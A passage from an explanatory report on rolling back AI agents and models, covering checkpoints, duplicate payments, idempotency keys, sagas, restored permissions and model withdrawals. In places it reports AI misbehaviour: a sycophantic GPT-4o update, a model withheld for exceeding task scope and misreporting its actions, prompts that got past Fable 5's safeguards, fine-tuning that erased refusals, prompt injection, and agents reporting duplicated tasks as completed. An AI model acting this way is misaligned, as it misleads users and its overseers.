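| Step 50 | Damaged | 15 | 0 |
| Step 40 | Damaged | 25 | 0 |
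| Step 30 | Correct | 35 | 9 |
| Step 20 | Correct | 45 | 19 |
| Start | Correct | 65 | 39 |

The best checkpoint to restore is the one from step 30, because later ones contain the fault and earlier ones would discard more good work. The agent would have kept its work from steps 31 to 39 if the harness had saved just before every tenth step, or after every step.

A harness that kept only its three newest checkpoints would have no correct price list. In general, if a harness saves a checkpoint every *c* steps and a fault goes unnoticed for *d* steps, the number of checkpoints that contain the fault can reach *d*/*c*, rounded down, plus one. The harness has to keep at least one more than that, which is four in this example. The owner rarely knows *d* in advance, so it makes sense to keep a few much older checkpoints as well as the recent ones.

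The harness would not detect a problem with the step 50 checkpoint, because it checks that the copy is complete but not that the prices are correct. Running the tests before each save would have caught this fault at step 40. If the tests missed a fault, however, the harness would label a damaged checkpoint as safe.

If a test can detect the fault in an old checkpoint, the harness can find the restore point by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints it searches. For example, it tests step 30 (correct), step 50 (damaged) and step 40 (damaged), then chooses step 30.

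Without such a test, the checkpoint has to be chosen from descriptions. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this in a method called *rollback-induced reflection*. The model first identifies a stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then compares short summaries of the checkpoints in that stretch and tries to pick the latest one without the fault.

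The summaries may not be enough, because a state that looks healthy can still lead to a dead end. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches notes to each restore point, recording what the agent tried from there and how it turned out.

Steps 41 to 65 may also include good work, such as a new page for entering codes. The owner could keep that work by restoring only the price list from step 30, and Hermes lets users restore a single file. But if the agent used the damaged prices at step 52 to calculate a discount table, that table would still be wrong.

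### What the agent should remember afterwards

If the harness restores the files but keeps the whole conversation, the agent will read about edits that no longer exist. If it also rolls back the conversation, the agent won't know about a script it ran after the checkpoint and may run it again. Most recent designs therefore preserve some information through the rollback.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both the agent's workspace and its context, then adds a short *rewind memory*. The agent decides when to go back and picks a checkpoint from a list that summarises each step. It also writes the memory, which might include a disproved hypothesis or another strategy to try.

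They tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that the work fails. The run ends if the same requirement fails five times in a row.

GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it carried on after each failure, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. AgentRewind also did better than starting again with notes from earlier attempts, and better than carrying on while a second model blocked unsafe actions. The Astropy task, which used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows how AgentRewind helps. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue some files, including six deliberately broken ones, without changing the broken ones. A wrong setting made the cataloguing program overwrite them.

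The agent that carried on made new broken files that did not match the originals. The agent that started again got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent using AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

Removing one part of AgentRewind at a time gives a less flattering picture of rollback in general:

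| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files and memory, but no return to the earlier context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files and context, but no memory | 51.2% |
| Context and memory, but no return to the earlier files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than not rewinding, so relying on the harness's records alone is risky for an agent that edits files. Rewinding without a memory was also worse than carrying on, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistakes.

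The benefit depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, removing about a fifth of the failures. It removed two thirds on MettleBench, whose tasks include many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. When Zhuang and colleagues started from 50 runs that had already failed, AgentRewind rescued 30%, while continuing without it rescued 8%. MettleBench also uses a reliable program to notify the agent when its work has failed, and the shop's owner may not have such a program.

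Rollback-induced reflection relies less on the agent to notice problems. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer model also checks the run at intervals and decides whether to roll back. Yu and colleagues compared it with five other methods on text-based household tasks, simulated science experiments, and questions that require tools. With three different models, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. Reflexion, which adds written feedback without restoring the environment, did slightly better in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

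On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with reflection alone and 76.8% with both. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, succeeded only 53.5% of the time, even though it rolled back about three times per task, compared with an average of fewer than one for rollback-induced reflection.

Information carried across a rollback can mislead the agent because it comes from the failed attempt. Suppose the agent notes at step 65, "The table for discount codes is ready." After a rollback to step 30, the table no longer exists, and an agent that trusts the note will write code that cannot work. A lesson can also be too broad. "Never change the price list with a script" would prevent a repeat of the mistake, but it would also rule out a correct script that the job needs.

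Yu and colleagues address this by setting rules for what the memory may hold. It contains the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, a history of earlier attempts, and an explanation of the latest failure. It excludes the agent's current state, which must come from the restored checkpoint. Anything the agent observed as a result of an undone action counts as history that the agent must check again. Their ablation removes the whole memory, so it does not show how much these rules contribute. They also report cases where a wrong diagnosis led the agent back to an approach that did not work.

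Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, instead keeps the full conversation and adds a notice that a rollback occurred, with a description of the restored state. This preserves all the evidence, including whatever misled the agent. AgentRewind's result of 65.9% without restoring the earlier context suggests that clearing the old conversation helps, although that variant differed in design from Planarian.

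The risk is greatest when something in the context caused the fault. If hidden instructions in a web page led the agent to run the script, the agent could repeat those instructions in its summary as a useful tip. A note based on the harness's log and the failed test would be safer, such as "The script at step 40 removed the pence from the price list." The agent can compare this note with the restored file before it does anything else.

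Returning the conversation to step 30 also deletes any rule the owner added later, such as a rule added at step 50 that discount codes must not apply to gift cards. The harness has to restate any such rule, as it must after compaction.

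## What can rollback not undo?

The agent in the price-list example worked on a copy of the shop, so a checkpoint could hold everything it changed. On the live shop, the agent also sends requests to services that other companies run. Suppose a customer orders a £40 lamp by email, and the agent charges the card that the customer has on file:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent asks the payment provider to charge £40.
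3. The provider charges the card, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives.
4. The harness treats the missing reply as a crash and restores the agent to the checkpoint.
5. The agent finds an unpaid order and charges the card again.

The customer has now paid £80. The checkpoint was sound, and the harness restored it correctly. Until step 5 the customer had paid once, as intended, so the recovery itself broke the shop's rule that no customer pays twice.

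Restoring a checkpoint overwrites new data with old, so the harness can restore only data it has the right to overwrite. If a shop's agent is rolled back after a transaction, the payment provider still has the transaction in its own ledger, but the agent no longer remembers it. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that a rewind makes the model effectively forget the later steps but does not manage external dependencies.

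*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of repeated or stale tool effects from 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate charges and re-sent emails. None of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

In classical planning research, an action is *reversible* if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). For example, changing a product description is reversible because the agent can put the old text back.

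A card charge is *compensatable* but can't be fully undone. A refund returns the money, but both transactions stay on the customer's statement, and another payment may have failed for lack of funds before the refund arrived. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

An *irreversible* effect has no adequate offset. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the customer has still read the first one. The clearest case is a disclosed secret. If the agent publishes the database password in a public repository, the owner can change the password to prevent further use. But anyone who has already used it to copy the customers' addresses still has them, and addresses are harder to change than a password. Rolling back the repository removes only the shop's own copy of the leak, and may also remove the evidence of what leaked.

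An effect can move from one class to another. A wrong price is reversible until somebody buys at it, and a deletion is reversible only while a backup exists. A successful "delete" command is poor evidence that the agent has undone something. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a draft restores the earlier state, while deleting the record of a delivered message does not retract it. Their system treats an action as reversible only if the service's declared capabilities include a way to reverse it.

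### Five ways a correct restore can fail

The double charge is one of five failure conditions that Wu and colleagues identified in their study of agent checkpoints. All five can occur by accident, with an intact checkpoint and a recovery mechanism that works as documented:

1. *State missing from the checkpoint.* An agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid. After a crash, the harness restores this record, but the file was not in the checkpoint and comes back from an old template. The agent then deploys a file that it never checked.
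2. *Inconsistent saved states.* An agent repairs a security flaw, and the tests pass. The harness restores the conversation from after the tests and the files from before the repair. Both are genuine, but they never existed together, and the agent may submit the flawed file as tested.
3. *A changed outside world.* An agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company. After a rollback, the agent uses the old list and sends documents to a former employee.
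4. *A replay that takes another path.* A release agent runs a random sample of the tests and finds a defect, but crashes before saving the result. After the restore it draws a different sample, which misses the defect, and it releases the software.
5. *Effects no longer on record.* An agent creates a new cloud credential and crashes before noting its identifier. After the restore it creates a second one. The first stays active, and nobody is keeping track of it.

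To measure how common these conditions are, Wu and colleagues used 347 tasks from two benchmarks, covering command-line work, databases and a simulated household. They ran each task on five frameworks, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and looked for mismatches that could change the outcome of the task. The table gives the share of the 347 runs in which each condition occurred:

| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent states | Changed world | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effects |
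|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

What rollback fails to restore depends mostly on what each system's recovery covers. LangGraph and CrewAI save only their own records, so state is nearly always missing after a rollback. Hermes and Cline can return the files and the conversation to different moments. E2B avoids both problems by taking snapshots of the whole sandbox, but these cannot restore anything outside the sandbox or make a model repeat its choices.

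These figures count hazards, many of which would have done no harm. They also cannot be used to rank the frameworks by safety, because the frameworks saved checkpoints at different moments. The last column probably understates the risk to the shop, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services, whereas the shop's agent charges cards and sends emails every day.

Some changed-world failures come from the agent's choice of words. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the saved states whose meaning depended on when the agent read them, most often "now" and "current state". If the shop's agent writes "charge the current price" in its notes and is rolled back after the price changes, the instruction will refer to the new price, whereas "charge £40" would keep its meaning.

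Even when none of the five conditions applies, a rollback may not help if the agent's plan was wrong from the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a rollback.

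### Idempotency keys

The harness cannot reliably prevent errors like the double charge by changing whether it saves its record before or after the agent acts. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks with outside effects, interrupting each one between the action and the record. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted first, because the crash left an effect with no record and the agent repeated it. It failed in 93 when the record came first, because the record showed a payment that had never happened and the agent skipped it.

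The standard solution works only if the service supports it. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to £40 is idempotent, but adding a £40 charge is not. An *idempotency key* makes a request for such a charge safe to repeat. The client attaches a unique label to the request, and the service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the card again.

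This works whether the first request failed, succeeded or is still on its way. But the service must support keys, the client must send the same key again, and the service must still have it stored. The payment company Stripe may remove a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing service Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. If the shop's owner restores yesterday's checkpoint, the keys in it may have expired, and resending a request could then repeat the original action. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises clients to retry for up to 24 hours and then to stop and find out what happened.

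Li tested how much keys help by running nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks with injected faults. Offering a key on every kind of request that needed one, with no other change, reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% because agents used the keys. All the remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

### Checking before repeating

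If a service does not support keys, the agent can check whether the first request took effect before it sends another. In Li's tests, the six frontier models nearly always did this when a confirmation was lost, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. The models had been instructed to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, weaker models in particular checked less and duplicated more.

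An agent that checks whether a request succeeded before retrying it can still create a duplicate if the first request is in progress. As *RetryBench* (2026) explains, a lookup that finds nothing can mean that the request failed, is still running, or finished but is not yet visible. When requests took effect late, the frontier models Li tested created duplicates in 56% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did best, creating them in 25% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 created them in 68%.

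Better reasoning cannot close this gap completely, as Li shows in a short proof. The proof compares a case in which the £40 request never takes effect with one in which it takes effect late. Until the late request takes effect, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that eventually retries in the first case, as it must to charge the customer at all, will therefore also retry in the second. If the original request then goes through, the customer pays twice.

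Waiting solves the problem only if the service has a known limit on how late a request can take effect, and few services publish one. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced the right result in 99% of cases, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

Agents can also trust a lookup too much. The frontier models Li tested duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, compared with 13% of actions they could not look up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a person, who could see what had happened. Automatic retries were even worse. When the harness silently resent failed requests, the share of tasks with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%.

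The agent's report will rarely reveal the mistake. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The shop therefore needs a detector that reads the provider's records, like the scheduled job that found the 4,000 missing orders.

Preventing a duplicate also does not establish whether the original action succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a harness that kept a ledger of its actions and used keys, but did not consult the service after a crash. In 100 crashes just after an action took effect, the harness never repeated the action, but it also never established that the action had succeeded. In the shop, the customer would have paid once and might never receive the lamp. When Xu let the harness compare its ledger with the service's records, a step called *reconciliation*, it resolved all 100 cases.

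The full system completed about a seventh as many actions per second as one with no safeguards. On the slower of two test machines, it still completed three per second, which is more than enough for a small shop.

Zhu and colleagues offer a way to choose between these options. The harness lists every state of the world that fits the evidence and permits an action only if it would break no rule in any of them. After the lost confirmation, the card may have been charged, may be about to be charged, or may not be charged at all. Retrying with the same key is safe in all three cases while the key is valid, but a new charge is safe only in the last. Once the key has expired, the harness can keep looking for evidence or hand the case to a person.

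In the test, two models worked under this rule on 58 pairs of simulated tasks. With recommendations from a planning program, they completed 30 in a way the evidence could confirm, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. The planner had a list of everything the services might do, and the shop's owner would have to write that list.

### When the agent rewrites its request

An ordinary program that restarts from a checkpoint sends exactly the same request as before, but an agent generates its request again and may change the reference number, reword the description or round the amount. Even at a sampling temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. If the new request has a different key, the payment provider finds no match and processes a new payment.

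Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent made up a reference number for each transfer. It paid twice in all ten trials in which they restored it to a point before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

Li's agents, by contrast, rarely changed a key, probably because they could still see it in their context, but a restore removes any key the agent created after the checkpoint. The harness should therefore create the key itself, tie it to the task ("charge for order 1182") and store it where a rollback won't erase it. It should also replace any key the agent supplies on a retry, since one agent in Li's tests added "-retry1" to the old key, which made it a new key.

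A service can instead calculate the key from selected fields of the request, since any rewording would change a hash of the whole request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework that does this with fields such as the customer and the amount, and by default blocks repeats for 24 hours. But if the customer wants a second £40 lamp that afternoon, the service will treat the new order as a retry and block it. Including the order number would prevent this, provided the agent copies it correctly.

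ACRFence, the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, compares the meaning of requests. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log and chooses one of three responses:

- If the call has the same intent as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and does not run the call again.
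- If the call differs in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The call can go ahead only as an explicit *fork*, a declared new branch of the work.
- If the call relies on a credential that the agent has already used up, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. A false match would make the shop skip a payment it owes, and a missed match would make it pay twice. The log is also less useful in the lamp case because it has no recorded response to return. It would show that the harness had sent the request, but the harness would still have to query the provider to find out what happened.

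### Delaying and compensating

A harness can delay some effects until the work behind them passes its checks, a method called *delayed commitment*. The shop's harness could hold the agent's emails in an outbox and send them only after the tests pass. If it rolls back before then, it deletes the emails before customers receive them. According to Zhu and colleagues, a system called Atomix delays irreversible effects in this way and lets reversible ones proceed.

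Delaying an effect works only if the agent can continue without the result. The agent can finish most jobs before an email goes out, but it may need to know whether a card payment succeeded before it books a courier. Delay also doesn't solve the problem of lost confirmations, because the harness must eventually send the email and may not receive confirmation that it arrived. A delayed effect therefore still needs a key or a lookup.

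The main method for handling effects that have already happened comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*, so that it doesn't tie up a database for hours. The system guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or it runs *compensating transactions* to repair the part that was done.

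Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied this to agents. Each step *T* has a compensating step *C*. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄ fails, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

In the shop, the steps might be to reserve a lamp, charge the card, book a courier and print the label. If the label fails, the agent cancels the courier, refunds the card and releases the lamp. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent released the lamp first, another customer could buy it while the courier was still on the way to collect it. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so it doesn't undo unrelated work.

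A compensation is a new action, so it can also go wrong. The confirmation of a refund can get lost too, so the refund needs its own key. A saga does not hide its intermediate state, so other people may act on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents working at the same time may have to coordinate their compensations. Otherwise, one agent could refund the lamp while another sends a replacement.

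Someone also has to choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for having a language model find both the action and its inputs, since the model can invent either. The owner of a shop with a few services can write the pairs by hand, such as charge and refund or book and cancel. Sending an email has no compensating action, so it makes sense to put it last in the saga, when no later step can fail.

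The method also depends on what the services offer. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that the software that runs an agent has little more than a key and a compensating action for dealing with an effect such as an unwanted payment. It proposes that services accept a label for the whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it. A service could still reverse only what it controls.

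### Permissions that come back

A restore can also give the agent back rights it should no longer have. Suppose the owner approves a single £200 refund by giving the agent a token that should work only once. The agent uses it, and an hour later the harness rolls the agent back to a point just after the approval. The token is in the agent's context again, with no record that the agent has used it.

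Whether a used token still works depends on how the service checks it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

That list must survive the rollback. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. Someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot of Vault's database, and the token reappeared when they restored the snapshot, presumably because Vault had saved the token in the snapshot before marking it as used. Nobody could revoke the restored token.

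Lasting permissions carry the same risk. If the owner gave the agent deletion rights on Monday and withdrew them on Tuesday, restoring Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday may bring them back. The harness should keep records of grants, withdrawals and used tokens outside the recovery boundary and apply the current records after every restore. There is little evidence on how well agent systems do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found none that tested the rollback of tool effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

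The owner can limit the damage by approving an exact action rather than a type of action. For example, a token might cover only "refund £200 for order 1097" with that refund's idempotency key. If a rollback restores the token after it has been used, the agent can only repeat the same request, which the provider will recognise as a duplicate for as long as it stores the key.

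## When is a whole model returned to an earlier version?

Restoring an agent's files, conversation and permissions leaves the model unchanged. If the shop's agent mishandles refunds because of its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, it will run the same model after returning to any checkpoint and may repeat the mistake. The remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model. The shop's owner can do this for one agent by changing a setting, while the company that provides the model can do it for everyone who uses it.

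A provider that prepares for this usually works in five stages:

1. *Staged release.* It gives the new version to a small share of users and leaves the rest on the old one.
2. *Comparison.* It runs both versions on the same tests and compares how they do in real use.
3. *Trigger.* It decides in advance which results will start a reversal, such as a rise in unauthorised actions.
4. *Switch back.* It sends requests to the old version again, which works only if it has kept that version ready.
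5. *Another attempt.* It fixes the fault, adds a test for it and starts again with a small share of users.

A small first stage can reveal only fairly common faults. If a fault appears in a fraction *r* of conversations and the detector misses a fraction *m* of cases, the provider needs about 3 / (*r*(1 − *m*)) conversations for a 95% chance of at least one correct alarm. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 therefore requires about 60,000 conversations if the detector misses half the cases. If the provider has no detector for the fault, *m* is 1 and no number of conversations is enough.

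The comparison can also use recorded work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly through a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. The company also tried old jailbreaks on Astra, a form of *regression testing*, which checks that earlier fixes still work.

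### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known reversal of a released model, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

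OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had just trained the model to earn them. A larger trial would probably have looked just as good.

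The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The recovery time *T* was therefore around four days, and OpenAI spent more of it noticing the problem than switching versions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback could not undo the advice they had already received.

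OpenAI then changed its release conditions. It added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Models withheld and withdrawn in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", in a phrase quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within the authorised scope of a task and one of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These weaknesses would have mattered more because, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI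 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

Withholding a model is a confining mechanism, because users never leave the old version, so there is nothing to restore. Two days later, Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

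The best-documented withdrawal of 2026 involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released both on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

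The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos.

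Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 could return without any change to its weights. The 99% figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

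### Safety lost through further training

A model can also become less safe after release if a customer trains it further. Suppose the shop's owner *fine-tunes* a model (trains it a little more) on 1,000 old emails so that its replies match the shop's style. This training changes the model's weights, so starting a new conversation won't undo its effect, as it would for drift during use.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a few training passes through entirely benign data erased a model's refusals. Harmful data does such damage faster. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on small sets of examples, 10% of them harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to an average of 70.7% of test questions across four tasks. The best earlier defence they tried reduced this to 25.1%.

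The direct way to catch such damage is to save the weights at intervals during training and ask each saved copy the same harmful questions. If the share of harmful answers exceeds a limit, the trainer stops and returns to the last copy within the limit. With 1,000 questions, a measured rate of 8% is accurate to within about two percentage points, but with 50 it could be off by seven or eight.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader alarm for models that improve their own work over repeated cycles. It combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution of the outputs into one index, and the process stops if the index passes 0.44. Of 3,780 cycles, 170 (4.5%) undid earlier gains, and 117 of those came from a single task. This is weak evidence for monitoring training, because the model seems to have revised its answers, not its weights. The paper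 is also inconsistent, giving the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

### Why distance from the original is a poor alarm

Measuring how far the weights have moved would take less work than testing each copy. The usual measure is the *L2 distance*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. Some defences limit this distance during fine-tuning, on the assumption that a model close to the original will behave like it.

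Lu, Sha and colleagues tested the assumption by training a model on harmful examples while keeping the distance its weights moved below 1. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Harmless training on ordinary tasks moved the weights by more than 2. An alarm set at a distance of 1 would therefore have missed the dangerous model and flagged the harmless training.

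Training can move a model a long way while keeping it at a distance of 0.9 from the original, because all the models at that distance form a sphere around the original in a space with billions of dimensions. Measuring activations had the same weakness. In a similar test, their distance from the original stayed at about 35 while harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Monitoring one dangerous direction would not help much either, since training restored the harmful behaviour in every trial even when the researchers confined its changes to a randomly chosen direction.

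These stress tests combined a harmful training goal with a limit on distance. They prove that a small distance does not guarantee safety, but they are weaker evidence of how often distance would mislead someone fine-tuning on ordinary emails.

Peng and colleagues argue from algebra that limits on weights or activations alone leave a gap. One layer of a model multiplies its input *h* by its weights *W*. Leaving aside a scaling factor, small changes in both alter the output by approximately:

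*W*₀ · Δ*h* + Δ*W* · *h*₀

Here *W*₀ and *h*₀ are the original values, and Δ marks a change. Limiting Δ*W* does not limit the first term, and limiting Δ*h* for known prompts does not control the second term for new prompts. Peng and colleagues therefore limit both, and report the lowest harmful scores among the methods they compared on four models. Their argument against limiting weights alone is less general than it looks, because the same prompt would produce the same activations if no weight in any layer changed. Δ*h* must therefore come from weight changes in earlier layers.

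*Safety Anchor* limits how much fine-tuning changes a model's final activations, which the model uses to calculate the next token. The researchers record the original model's final activations on a few harmful questions, then add a penalty during fine-tuning when the new model's final activations on those questions differ. With eight questions, harmful answers fell to an average of 5.7%, and performance on the intended tasks stayed about the same. Only whoever runs the training can apply this penalty, so it suits a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers.

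### Going part of the way back

If the shop's model has already lost some of its safety, returning to the original weights would also remove the email style. *Partial reversion* tries to keep the useful part. In its simplest form, it moves every weight a fraction of the way back:

*new weight* = *original* + *α* × (*fine-tuned* − *original*)

Setting *α* = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and *α* = 0 is a full rollback. Setting *α* = 0.5 halves the distance from the earlier version but may not halve the harm, so the owner would have to test each setting. Other methods are more selective. Peng and colleagues describe Antidote, which after fine-tuning removes parameters it identifies as harmful, and SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with layers trained for safety.

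Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, try to restore the original model's safe behaviour without returning to its weights. Their method uses the fine-tuned model's *loss*, which is high for text to which the model assigns a low probability. It raises the loss on harmful examples as far as it can, while letting the loss on useful examples rise by no more than 0.1. They report fewer harmful responses, with task performance maintained or improved.

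They expected this to work because fine-tuning had kept the pattern of losses on harmful material largely intact. Across three models, the losses before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.995 on harmful examples, but −0.47 to 0.86 on other specialised material. They conclude that fine-tuning displaces safe behaviour without erasing it. However, the correlation would be a poor way to detect a decline in safety, because if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the model would be less safe and the correlation would still be 1.

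### When the old version does not help

An earlier version may have the same fault. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that stayed available throughout the shutdown, could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and write the demonstration. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did not remove the ability that Anthropic believes prompted the withdrawal. Since Fable 5 returned, the new classifier has sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Before switching back, a provider should run the failing case on the earlier version.

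Sometimes there is no suitable earlier version to return to. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the model. Deactivation stops the model from acting, as the stop button does, but it does not repair any damage at Hugging Face.

The old version can also be hard to identify, because many customers request a model by an *alias*, a short name such as "opus" that points to whichever version the provider has chosen. tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity* (2026) describes what can go wrong when the provider changes the version behind the alias. An engineer who restores the old setting may get the new model again. If nobody at the company changed anything, the team may spend the first half hour looking for its own mistake. The shop's owner can avoid this by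 requesting an exact version and logging which version handled each task.

The owner's instructions may have changed too. For example, the owner may have deleted a reminder to check for earlier refunds because the newer model never needed it, and the old model would then run without it. The instructions and tool settings should be returned to their earlier versions along with the model.

A developer cannot return every copy of a model to an earlier version after publishing its weights. Meta can stop offering Llama 3.1 for download, but it cannot delete other people's copies, and anyone who has one can fine-tune it without a safety penalty.

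### Who can order a withdrawal

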